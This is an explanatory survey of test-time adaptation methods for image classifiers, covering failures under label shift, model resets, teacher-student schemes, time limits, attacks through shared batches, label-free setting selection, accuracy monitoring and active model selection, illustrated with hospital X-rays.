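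Under strong label shift, a batch may consist almost entirely of one class, and recomputing the statistics then removes the evidence for that class. For example, a channel might average 4 on X-rays with pneumonia and 0 on healthy ones, in a training set with equal numbers of each. Subtracting the training mean of 2 puts sick patients at +2 and healthy ones at −2. But in a batch of only sick patients the mean is 4, so subtracting it puts them all at 0, midway between the two classes. This accounts for nearly all of Tent's failure here, since recomputing the statistics without entropy minimisation gave an error of 77.8%. With a milder label shift, Tent's error was 16.2%, still far above the 6.5% without adaptation.

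Zhao and colleagues credit MEMO's 0.1% error under label shift to its working on individual images, but the oracle probably helped. A method that treats each image separately and then resets should do equally well in any order, yet MEMO's error on CIFAR10-C was 38.1% in random order and 12.7% when similar images arrived together. When a batch is nearly all one class, pushing every image towards a single label can be right for the whole batch, and the oracle's true labels show when it is.

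In Colored MNIST, only the link between colour and label reverses, so updating the normalisation statistics corrects little. The model's colour-based predictions are confidently wrong, and lowering entropy or training on pseudo-labels reinforces them. Online test-time training gave the best result on this dataset, but its 67.1% error is worse than guessing between the two classes. On Waterbirds, T3A and test-time training brought consistent improvements, but Tent and SHOT improved consistently only with impractical model selection.

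How much adaptation helps also depends on the original model. Zhao and colleagues found that networks trained with strong data augmentation gained less from adaptation, although they were still the most accurate afterwards.

### Resetting the model

Short benchmarks can miss harmful drift that develops slowly. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced streams of 7.5 million images, ten times longer than earlier ones, in which one corruption gradually changes into another. The paper also proposed a simple method, also called RDumb, which adapts with the same loss as ETA but restores the original model every 1,000 steps. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

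| Method | Shorter stream | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium | Long stream, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the shorter stream, ETA looks better than EATA, which adds the weight penalty. On the medium long stream, ETA falls to 1.1%, while EATA stays well above the unadapted model. But EATA can also do worse than the unadapted model. With a vision transformer on the medium stream, it scores 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

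Resetting works because a model adapts faster than it degrades. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 steps, or 12,500 images, and then lost accuracy more slowly. A reset therefore worsens predictions only briefly. The exact interval made little difference. On the labelled corruptions used to choose it, accuracy was 46.0% with resets every 500 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000.

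Those intervals suit a fast stream of images, but a hospital processing 200 X-rays a day in batches of 64 would wait 320 days for its first reset. Resets also don't guarantee an improvement on the original model. With one of the nine networks tested on the hard stream, RDumb scored 8.0% and the unadapted model 9.3%. An operator can't wait for the weights to become unusually large before resetting, because Press and colleagues found that this happened only after accuracy had collapsed.

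### Slow teachers and frozen teachers

CoTTA's slowly changing teacher was meant to keep pseudo-labels reliable. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, show why this only delays the damage. After $n$ updates, the teacher's weights are

$$\theta_n^{\text{teacher}}=\alpha^n\theta_0+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha^{\,n-i}\,\theta_i^{\text{student}}.$$

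With $\alpha=0.999$, the original weights $\theta_0$ make up 37% of the teacher's average after 1,000 steps but less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students that learned from the teacher's wrong labels.

Four methods that train a student model to match a teacher whose weights also change were tested on five long streams, with batches of 10 and of 64. Accuracy fell at least a point below that of the unadapted model in 21 of the 40 tests. Freezing the teacher at its original weights reduced that number to three. The student can still improve with a frozen teacher, because it has to match the teacher's predictions while receiving a differently altered version of the image.

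Freezing the teacher also limits how far the student can adapt. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, with batches of 64, CoTTA's accuracy was 52.8% with its usual slowly updated teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. But with batches of 10, which give noisier statistics and more updates for the same number of images, the usual version's accuracy was 3.8%. With batches of 64 and ten times the usual learning rate, it was 4.1%. The slow teacher is therefore better only if someone has found settings that suit the stream. RDumb had the highest average accuracy of all the methods with batches of 64, at 53.3%, but not with batches of 10.

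### When adaptation helps, harms or does nothing

Test-time adaptation can look much better on short streams. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, August 2026) tested three methods on CIFAR-10-C under each of 75 conditions (15 corruptions at five levels of severity). On average, Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points, EATA by 12.3 and recomputed statistics by 12.2.

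The gains were largest where the original model was least accurate. On the most severe impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%. Each method reduced accuracy in six or seven conditions, mostly slight changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small. With the slightest change in brightness, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. So if a hospital's new images differ only a little from the old ones, adaptation is of little use and may reduce accuracy somewhat.

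EATA's accuracy differed by only 0.09 points on average from that of recomputing the statistics alone. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's filters, and one threshold probably explains most of it. EATA skips an image as redundant when the cosine similarity between its prediction and the average prediction exceeds a limit. Guha Majumdar and Saha set this limit to 0.05, which Press and colleagues had used for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If the average prediction is spread evenly over $C$ classes, the cosine is never below $1/\sqrt C$, which is 0.03 for 1,000 classes but 0.32 for ten. The filter would therefore skip nearly every image in CIFAR-10-C.

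No collapse occurred in a stream of 256 batches. Tent's accuracy on noisy images rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when they returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. This is consistent with the results for *RDumb*, whose streams are much longer, at about 117,000 batches. Tent's accuracy rose from 83.8% with 32 images per batch to 85.1% with 128, then fell slightly to 84.8% with 512, perhaps because larger batches leave fewer updates.

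### Equal entropy, different accuracy

Underspecification also occurs during adaptation, so accuracy can depend on the random seed even when the settings are fixed. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (July 2026) used DeYO to adapt the same model to blurred photographs, one image at a time, with five random seeds. DeYO is an entropy-based method that also filters images by how much the prediction changes when an object's shape is destroyed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was only 34.6% accurate.

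One remedy is to adapt several copies of the normalisation parameters, encourage the copies to differ, and average their predictions. For a vision transformer that adapted to one image at a time, average accuracy over 15 corruptions was 60.6% with DeYO alone, 62.2% with a plain average of several copies, and 63.4% with the best method of making them differ. More than half of the gain came from averaging alone.

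Adapting several copies of a model doesn't always prevent failure, because the copies can fail together. Under label shift with fog, a convolutional network was 33.6% accurate without adaptation, 1.0% with Tent or DeYO, 1.4% with a plain average of copies and 4.3% with one of the methods that keep copies apart. This network's normalisation doesn't depend on the batch, so these failures can't be due to faulty batch statistics, unlike those in TTAB.

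### When answers are due in time

Most benchmarks send the next batch only after a model has finished adapting, but a camera keeps producing images in the meantime. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) measured how useful adaptation is under time limits, using nine methods on ImageNet-C. An ordinary network took about 39 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 images. Tent took 97 milliseconds and SAR took 195, mostly because of backpropagation.

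In the strictest test, a new batch arrived every 40 milliseconds, and the system lost any batch it couldn't process in time. Images in lost batches count as errors in the table.

| Method | Batches processed | Accuracy on those batches | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Recomputed statistics | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
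| ETA | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| SAR | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

CMF, the method that won most often without time limits, lost 211 of 240 comparisons under various limits. When batches arrived at a quarter of the speed, the ranking was almost the same as without limits, so a hospital with minutes to spare per X-ray can ignore this problem.

In a different test, each method had one second of extra computing time in total, after which its updates stopped and the model stayed as it was. Tent, ETA and SAR reached the limit within about 20 batches, and their accuracy afterwards was 0.1%, the level of random guessing. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to normalisation statistics accumulated from too few batches. The only gradient-based method to avoid this collapse was a version of SHOT that kept the source statistics, and its accuracy stayed at 32.2%. Stopping the updates therefore cannot replace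 restoring the original model.

### Adapting on untrusted inputs

With a fixed model, one person's input can't change the prediction for anyone else. Adaptation removes that protection, because the inputs in a batch share statistics and updates. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that a small fraction of malicious inputs can make an adapting model misclassify ordinary inputs in the same batch. Koziak and Guo (2026) point out in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* that the damage can carry over to later batches in online adaptation.

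*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) proposes computing the centre of each normalisation channel with a median instead of a mean. One extreme value can move a mean any distance, but the median stays within the range of the ordinary values as long as they are the majority. This change made seven adaptation methods more robust with little loss of accuracy on ordinary data. The entropy filters in existing methods did not reliably remove malicious inputs. Koziak and Guo's defence makes several altered versions of each input, discards the version whose features agree least with the others, and adapts on a weighted average of the remaining predictions. It improved resistance to attack on three image benchmarks. Neither defence restores the guarantee of a fixed model, so a service that accepts inputs from strangers has a reason not to let those inputs update a model that other people use.

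## Choosing the settings of test-time adaptation without target labels

Even a hospital that trusts all its inputs has to choose an adaptation method, a learning rate and the other settings before the first X-ray arrives. This is harder than choosing between classifiers A and B, which are finished models that the hospital can score on the same 1,000 images. An adapting model changes after every batch, so a setting's score on past batches doesn't measure the model that will classify the next patient. For example, a learning rate that helps for a week may still ruin the model over a year.

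The scores also become less informative. Low entropy on the target is informative about a finished model because the model wasn't trained to achieve it, but Tent trains models to minimize that entropy. Among several models adapted with Tent, the one with the lowest entropy may simply be the one that adaptation has changed most.

### Seven methods tuned by realistic rules

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much choosing settings without target labels reduces accuracy. They tested Tent, EATA, SAR, MEMO, LAME, AdaContrast and RMT. AdaContrast combines pseudo-labels with a loss that makes the features of two altered versions of an image similar and those of different images dissimilar. RMT trains a student model to match a slowly changing teacher model, and they used a version that needs no source data. They tried eight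 combinations of learning rate and momentum (how far earlier updates carry over into the current one) for each method except LAME, which has no learning rate. They tried eight more for EATA and SAR, which have extra settings. Images arrived in batches of ten.

They then used several rules to choose among the settings. One takes the setting whose adapted model is most accurate on held-out source data at the end of the stream. Another takes the setting that worked best on a different dataset, either ImageNet-C or, when ImageNet-C was the target, CIFAR-100-C. The remaining rules use entropy, soft neighbourhood density, or consistency, meaning how little the predictions change when the images are altered. For comparison, they also chose by accuracy on 100 randomly drawn target images with labels, and by the oracle.

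The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C, DomainNet-126, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2. The unadapted models averaged 44.2%.

| Method | Source accuracy | Other dataset | Entropy | Consistency | Soft neighbourhood density | 100 target labels | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 46.7 | 48.0 | 16.4 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 47.5 | 48.3 |
| EATA | 47.3 | 46.2 | 13.5 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
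| SAR | 46.4 | 45.0 | 26.0 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 48.3 | 49.0 |
| AdaContrast | 51.2 | 50.5 | 48.8 | 20.7 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| RMT | 47.0 | 47.4 | 45.8 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 48.4 | 48.9 |
| MEMO | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.9 |

The choice of rule changes which method looks best. Of these six methods, EATA ranks second and Tent last with the oracle, but Tent beats EATA under four of the five rules without target labels. EATA has more settings, which helps the oracle find a good one but makes the other rules more likely to pick a bad one.

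On ImageNet-C, EATA's score varied widely with how its settings were chosen. It reached 35.98% with the oracle, 32.25% with 100 target labels, 28.87% with source accuracy, 14.60% with settings from CIFAR-100-C and 1.96% with entropy. The unadapted model scored 17.97%. The median of EATA's candidate settings scored 18.74%, only 0.77 percentage points higher.

Choosing settings with the 100 labels did at least as well as choosing by source accuracy in 18 of 30 pairings of method and dataset, and at least as well as tuning on another dataset in 14. But it was better on average because it avoided collapsed settings. An accuracy near 30% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is too large to separate two good settings but small enough to reject a collapsed one.

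On DomainNet-126, careful selection could not have helped much. The unadapted model scored 54.71%, and only one of the seven methods, AdaContrast, beat it (56.51%), even with settings chosen by the oracle. The small batches are a likely cause. In tests by Sójka and colleagues on the same dataset, recomputing the normalisation statistics alone lowered accuracy from 54.7% to 49.6% with batches of ten images, but only to 54.4% with batches of 64. These results are a reason to keep the unadapted model among the candidates when tuning an adaptation method.

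These results still somewhat overstate how well the rules would work in practice, because each rule chooses after the whole stream has been processed. A hospital would have to run all 8 or 16 copies side by side, and the preferred copy could change during the stream. When Cygert and colleagues tracked SAR on ImageNet-R, choosing by consistency gave the best copy very early, then worse ones, and the best again only around the 1,100th batch.

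### When the score is also the training objective

The worst results in the table come from choosing a method's settings by the same quantity the method optimises. Tent, EATA and SAR all minimise entropy, and choosing their settings by entropy gave averages between 13.5% and 26.0%, far below the average without adaptation. AdaContrast trains its predictions to be consistent, and it did worst when its settings were chosen by consistency.

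Cygert and colleagues therefore suggest matching each method with a score it does not optimise: consistency for the three methods that minimise entropy, and soft neighbourhood density for AdaContrast, RMT and MEMO. Across the six methods, the gaps to the oracle in the table average 1.9 points with matched scores and 21.7 points when the score is each method's own type of objective. They average 1.7 points with source accuracy and 0.7 with the 100 labels.

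The matching rule is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from the same experiments that suggested it, and it did no better than source accuracy. It is mainly useful to someone who has no source data.

Selecting by entropy sometimes works even for Tent. On ImageNet-R, Tent's accuracy with entropy selection was 11.0% with batches of ten, 37.6% with batches of 32 and 42.8% with batches of 64, the last matching the oracle. Larger batches mean fewer updates, so probably no candidate had time to collapse, and the one that had adapted most had both the lowest entropy and the highest accuracy. For EATA on the same dataset, entropy selection still did badly with batches of 128. Entropy selection works until a candidate collapses, and entropy alone doesn't show when that has happened.

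A plot of EATA's candidates shows the same turning point. Accuracy rises as entropy falls to a threshold, then drops as entropy falls further. Selecting by consistency came closer to the best setting, but good and useless settings had similar consistency scores. Source accuracy was the only score that clearly separated collapsed models from working ones, though selecting by it usually missed the best working model.

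### A good setting for one pass can fail after ten

Cygert and colleagues also repeated the target data ten times without resetting the models. The table shows Tent's accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100-C, where the unadapted model scores 53.6%.

| Selection rule | One pass | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 59.93 | 60.36 |
| Best setting on ImageNet-C | 59.56 | 28.68 |
| Consistency | 59.56 | 36.09 |
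| Soft neighbourhood density | 40.78 | 1.91 |
| Entropy | 5.32 | 1.90 |
| Oracle | 60.16 | 60.36 |

Using the setting chosen on ImageNet-C lowered Tent's accuracy by 0.6 points over one pass and by almost 32 points over ten, although one of the same eight settings maintained accuracy throughout. The single-pass accuracies could not have been used to predict this difference.

Selecting by source accuracy still led to that setting, presumably because a collapsed model fails on source images too. But no choice of setting kept AdaContrast above the unadapted model over ten passes. Its best setting scored 49.5%, compared with 64.4% on one pass. On repeated ImageNet-R data, selecting by soft neighbourhood density led to an AdaContrast setting that scored 7.4%, although another setting scored 36.8%.

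Even if a setting works on a longer test stream, it can still fail after the test ends. Sójka and colleagues ran CoTTA with a teacher that changes more slowly than usual (an averaging weight of 0.9999). It did better than a frozen teacher over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, but far worse over 100. A hospital could replay its stored X-rays through each candidate setting for as many updates as it expects between resets, and check accuracy on the source data. That would at least expose settings that fail within the planned period.

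### Methods with little to tune

The method of choosing settings hardly affected MEMO's accuracy. On ImageNet-C, the five rules without target labels gave between 22.6% and 24.4%, compared with 25.0% for the oracle. MEMO restores the original model after every image, so the damage from a poor setting does not build up over a long stream.

This safety requires much more computing time. On ImageNet-C, MEMO took 47,344 seconds (about 13 hours), while Tent took 1,256 seconds (about 21 minutes). MEMO is therefore too slow for time limits like those Sreeram and colleagues imposed, though a hospital with a few hundred X-rays a day could still use it. MEMO's best accuracy on ImageNet-C was also six points below Tent's.

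LAME has even less to tune, but in Cygert and colleagues' tests it never beat the unadapted model. It was between 0.2 and 0.5 points worse on four datasets, and its score of 1.07% on ImageNetV2 is so low that something may have gone wrong in that run.

Freezing the teacher removes one setting, the averaging weight, and makes the choice of learning rate matter less. With 50 times the usual learning rate on repeated ImageNet-C data, AdaContrast's accuracy was 12.4% with its usual teacher and 32.7% with a frozen one. Freezing the teacher wasn't enough for RoTTA, another teacher-student method. At ten times the usual rate, its accuracy was 0.2% with its usual teacher and 4.1% with a frozen one, both below the unadapted model's 18.0%.

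### Settings borrowed from a corruption benchmark

Rusak and colleagues carried their settings over from ImageNet-C's held-out corruptions. They argue that papers on test-time adaptation should state how the settings were chosen. Their example is the AdaContrast paper, which reported beating Tent but used Tent's default settings on a new dataset, so Tent could probably have done better with tuning.

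Borrowing settings from another task works well if the two tasks are alike. In Cygert and colleagues' tests, the best settings on ImageNet-C were also the oracle's choice on ImageNet-R for five methods, and MEMO's were 0.04 points worse. Both datasets were tested with the same ImageNet network. Moving from CIFAR-100-C to ImageNet-C changes the network, the image size and the number of classes, and EATA fell to 14.60% with settings borrowed this way. Its results also varied widely between the three runs. EATA's redundancy threshold, which has to suit the number of classes, may be part of the cause.

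Corrupted photographs are very different from the second hospital's two-class X-rays. Settings that worked when the same network was moved between two other hospitals would therefore be a better guess than settings chosen on the photographs, as long as the streams were about the same length.

### Source accuracy after adaptation

Source accuracy may have given good results because adapted models follow the line between source and target accuracy much more closely than unadapted ones, as Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*. On the Camelyon17 tumour data, where source accuracy had been a poor guide, adapting with Tent raised the $R^2$ of this line from 0.33 to 0.97. Models adapted by the same method with different learning rates, batch sizes or numbers of steps mostly fell on the same line.

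They explain this with a simple model of a network's final features. Suppose the two classes, $y=\pm1$, have bell-shaped feature distributions with means $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in the source, and the shift only rescales them, to $y\alpha\mu$ and $\gamma^2\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has

$$\mathrm{acc}_S=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right),\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S),$$

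so every such classifier lies on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The line need not be close to equal accuracy, and adaptation can tighten it without closing the gap. If the shift also turns the means in another direction, different classifiers suffer differently and the line breaks up.

On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the cosine between source and target class means averaged 0.69 for unadapted networks and 0.99 after the networks recomputed their normalisation statistics. The slope predicted from the rescaling was 0.751, and the measured slope was 0.758. These results are good evidence for the explanation on image noise, but weaker evidence for shifts that networks can't correct in their normalisation layers. The linear fit was also weaker for T3A, which changes only the classifier.

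If the linear relationship between source and target accuracy holds, the setting with the highest source accuracy also has the highest target accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points Tent's accuracy fell short of the best available when Kim and colleagues varied only the learning rate.

| Selection rule | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 0.7 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
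| InfoMax | 2.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 46.4 |
| MixVal | 7.0 | 12.8 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Entropy | 8.9 | 20.5 | 10.2 | 48.4 |

Choosing settings by source accuracy never failed completely, but it lost 9.7 points on ImageNet-C. Models with very small learning rates, such as 0.00001, did not fall on the line there. They had hardly adapted, so they probably kept their source accuracy without gaining much on the target. Source accuracy can favour settings that adapt too little, whereas entropy favours settings that adapt too much.

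Source accuracy can't be used to compare Tent with SHOT, because each method has its own line relating source accuracy to target accuracy. Kim and colleagues estimated each line from the agreement between models, then used it to estimate the target accuracy of each method's best setting. On CIFAR-10-C, these estimates ranked five methods correctly. On Camelyon17, the estimates from ALine-D had an average error of 13.5 points for unadapted models and 2.3 points after Tent. The procedure needs several models and some source data, though 5% of the original source data gave nearly the same accuracy estimates.

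### Estimating accuracy during use

If no setting is safe in advance, the hospital can watch the model and reset it when accuracy seems to fall. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, estimate accuracy from the adapting model alone. For each batch, the program runs the model ten more times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and measures the share $D$ of predictions that change. Under some calibration assumptions, $D$ equals the error rate. A collapsed model gives the same confident answer every time, so $D$ would be close to zero when the error is highest. The method corrects for this with the entropy of the average prediction:

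$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}=\Big(\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log C}\Big)^{-3}D.$$

If predictions spread evenly over the classes, the factor is 1. As they concentrate on a few classes, it grows quickly.

On a stream of changing corruptions in CIFAR-100-C, the estimates were off by an average of 5.7 points across six adaptation methods, compared with 22.3 for source accuracy and 40.7 for average confidence. On ImageNet-C, the average error was 9.2 points, but it reached 19.2 for one method.

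Lee and colleagues then reset the model whenever the last five accuracy estimates were lower than the five before, or an estimate fell below 20%. This raised Tent's accuracy by 36.8 points and EATA's by 48.6. But it lowered SAR's by 5.7, RoTTA's by 6.0 and SoTTA's (another method designed for stability) by 5.0, because these methods were working and the resets erased what they had learned. The average gain of 11.7 points therefore comes almost entirely from Tent and EATA, which had failed.

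The correction also assumes balanced classes. Suppose 10% of the second hospital's patients have pneumonia, the model's average prediction matches that rate, and dropout changes 10% of its answers. The entropy ratio is then 0.469, so the factor is 9.7 and the estimated error is 97%. The program would reset a model that may be working well.

### Alarms with a limit on false alarms

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, aim for an alarm rather than an estimate. The alarm should sound when the model's average error since deployment exceeds its source error by more than a tolerance, such as five points. Call a prediction uncertain if its confidence is below a threshold. By definition,

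$$\text{error}=p(\text{uncertain})-p(\text{uncertain, right})+p(\text{confident, wrong}).$$

Only the first term on the right can be measured on the target. The method drops the other two terms and instead subtracts the share of source predictions that were uncertain but correct. The result is a lower bound on the target error if, on average over time, the share of uncertain but correct predictions rises from source to target by no more than the share of confident errors on the target. After each update, the method resets the threshold using labelled source images, because adaptation techniques like Tent make all predictions more confident.

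The alarm sounds when this limit, adjusted cautiously for sampling error, passes the tolerated level. If the assumption holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20% with the paper's settings, however long the monitoring lasts. There is no similar guarantee that the alarm will sound when it should.

In the earlier example of average thresholded confidence, A's source error is 8%, so a tolerance of five points puts the alarm level at 13%. At the first hospital, 3% of A's predictions were uncertain but right, and this share is subtracted from the uncertain share after each shift to give a lower limit on the error. With blurrier images, 15% of predictions are uncertain, so the limit is 12%, while the true error is 15%. With confident errors, only 6% are uncertain, so the limit is 3%, while the true error is 22%. Both limits are correct, but neither sets off the alarm, even though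 both true errors are above 13%.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. It stayed silent on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on satellite images where the error rose but remained tolerable. It sounded within 25 steps on severely noisy photographs, and also when they made Tent collapse with a learning rate of 0.1. It failed for T3A and a similar method, which adapt only the last layer, until the researchers replaced confidence with the distance to the nearest class prototype.

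Averaging the error since deployment also delays detection. If a model has run for 1,000 batches at 8% error and then jumps to 50%, the running average needs 136 more batches to pass 13%, even if every label is known. A hospital could shorten the delay by restarting the monitor regularly, but it would then get more false alarms overall.

### Resets triggered by concentrated predictions

A reset costs less than taking a model offline, so its trigger can afford more false alarms. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, average the network's raw scores over each batch, turn the average into probabilities $\hat p$ and compute

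$$K_t=\sum_c\hat p_c\log\hat p_c,$$

which rises as predictions concentrate on fewer classes. A reset follows when $K_t$ exceeds its own running average. A hospital where most patients are healthy therefore has a high normal level, and only a departure from it counts. The program restores the layers nearest the output first, since label errors tend to corrupt those earliest, and restores more of them the larger the departure.

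They added this to ROID, which already averages the current weights with the source weights, and tested it on the long streams introduced with RDumb. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with full resets at fixed intervals | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with triggered partial resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Both the timing and the partial resets contributed. On one version of each stream, the full method averaged 38.3%, compared with 35.9% when the timing was fixed and 35.4% when every reset restored the whole network. The method also adjusts two of its settings during use, based on how often the adapted model disagrees with the source model. Fixing either setting lowered the average by about half a point.

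Triggered resets seem better than a fixed schedule when nobody knows how long conditions will last. When corruptions on the hard stream lasted for random periods, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while triggered resets raised it to 21.6%. False alarms did little damage, and in one test a more sensitive trigger improved accuracy.

The trigger is sensitive to how it is calculated, though. When Lim and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead of the raw scores, accuracy on the hard stream fell to 0.69%. The trigger also has its own settings, including its starting level, the speed of the running average and the smallest share of layers to restore. Lim and colleagues chose these on 5% of one held-out stream from the hard level and used them on every dataset. All of those datasets have at least 109 classes, so a hospital with only two classes would be using settings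 chosen for a very different task.

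## What a small number of target labels adds

Suppose a radiologist has time to label 100 of the second hospital's 1,000 X-rays, and classifiers A and B are nearly tied. The choice of X-rays affects how much those labels help identify the better classifier.

### One hundred labels, drawn two ways

Score each X-ray +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if the two agree. The average score is A's lead over B, $\Delta$. The classifiers disagree on a share $d=0.2$ of the images, so the squared score averages $d$ and the variance is $d-\Delta^2$. Near a tie $\Delta^2$ is negligible, and with $n=100$ X-rays drawn at random the standard error of the lead is

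$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{100}}=4.5\text{ points}.$$

About 80 of those 100 readings go to images that score zero whatever the diagnosis. The radiologist could instead read 100 X-rays drawn at random from the 200 disagreements. A's lead, as before, is $d(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the share of disagreements on which it is right. With $m$ labels the standard error of $q$ is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/m}$, or 5 points near a tie, and the standard error of the lead is $2d$ times that:

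$$2d\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}}\approx\frac{d}{\sqrt m}=\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{100}}=2\text{ points}.$$

When classifiers A and B are nearly tied in accuracy, a label for an input on which they disagree is as informative as $1/d$ random labels, where $d$ is the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. With $d = 0.2$, 100 labels from the disagreements are as informative as 500 random ones. If A's true lead is 2.4 points, choosing the classifier that did better on the sample picks A about 70% of the time with 100 random labels and 89% of the time with 100 from the disagreements. Picking A 95% of the time would take about 940 random labels or 190 from the disagreements. Halving the lead quadruples the number of labels needed in both cases.

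The second sample can't show how accurate either classifier is. If A is right on 112 of the 200 disagreements, its accuracy on the 1,000 X-rays could be anything from 11.2% to 91.2%, depending on how many of the 800 unread X-rays it got right. A hospital that requires 88% would know which classifier to prefer but not whether to use it. Splitting the labels between the images where the classifiers agree and those where they disagree is a sensible compromise. The table assumes that the classifiers are right on 95% of the images where they agree, and that the hospital weights the two groups by their true shares.

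| Where the 100 labels come from | Standard error of A's lead | Standard error of A's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All X-rays, at random | 4.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Disagreements only | 2.0 points | Cannot be estimated |
| 50 disagreements, 50 agreements | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |

With more than two classes, the two candidates can disagree on an example and both be wrong, in which case its label favours neither. The rest of the argument still holds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, show that only examples on which the candidates disagree add to the variance of a comparison, however many classes there are.

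### Choosing the next input to label

With dozens of candidate models, there is no single set of disagreements to sample from, and each label can rule out some candidates. Active model selection therefore chooses inputs to label one at a time, aiming to find the best candidate with as few labels as possible.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* proposes CODA, a method that describes each candidate $k$ by a confusion matrix. The entry $M_{k,c,c'}$ is the chance that the candidate predicts class $c'$ when the true class is $c$. CODA can therefore use one label to learn about many inputs. For example, if a candidate misses one case of viral pneumonia, CODA lowers its estimate of how well that candidate recognises the disease in general.

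Before any labels arrive, CODA gives each input a consensus label from the candidates' average prediction, as EnsV does. Comparing each candidate's predictions with these labels gives a provisional matrix $\hat M_k$. CODA blends it with a cautious guess $\beta$, under which a candidate is right half the time on every class:

$$\theta_{k,c,c'}=\frac{\beta_{c,c'}+\alpha\,\hat M_{k,c,c'}}{T}.$$

The constants $\alpha=0.1$ and $T=0.5$ set the influence of the consensus and the strength of the starting belief. The numbers $\theta$ define a probability distribution over each row of the matrix, so CODA tracks how uncertain it is about each candidate as well as its best guess. From these distributions it computes the probability that each candidate is the best,

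$$P_{\text{best}}(k)=\int_0^1 f_k(x)\prod_{l\neq k}F_l(x)\,dx,$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the density of candidate $k$'s accuracy at $x$ and $F_l(x)$ is the probability that candidate $l$'s accuracy is below $x$.

To choose the next input, CODA calculates how $P_{\text{best}}$ would change under every possible label for every unlabelled input. It averages over the labels, weighted by their probability, and selects the input whose label should reduce the entropy of $P_{\text{best}}$ the most. Once the true class $c$ is known, CODA adds $\eta$ to $\theta_{k,c,c'}$ for every candidate $k$, where $c'$ is the class that candidate predicted. The textbook update would add 1, but CODA uses $\eta = 0.01$ because smaller steps were more stable. It then recomputes $P_{\text{best}}$, identifies the leading candidate and repeats.

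### How many labels this saved

The benchmark has 26 tasks and more than 3,500 models. Twelve tasks are transfers between visual styles in DomainNet-126, each with 200 checkpoints from ten adaptation algorithms. Four are real shifts, including the Camelyon17 tumour data, and ten use public models for images or text. CODA found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels on more than half the tasks, and with fewer than 100 on more than 80% of them. Earlier methods often needed hundreds or thousands. The paper reports that CODA needs upwards of 70% fewer labels than the best earlier method, ModelSelector. That method multiplies a candidate's probability of being best by a fixed factor each time the candidate predicts a label correctly.

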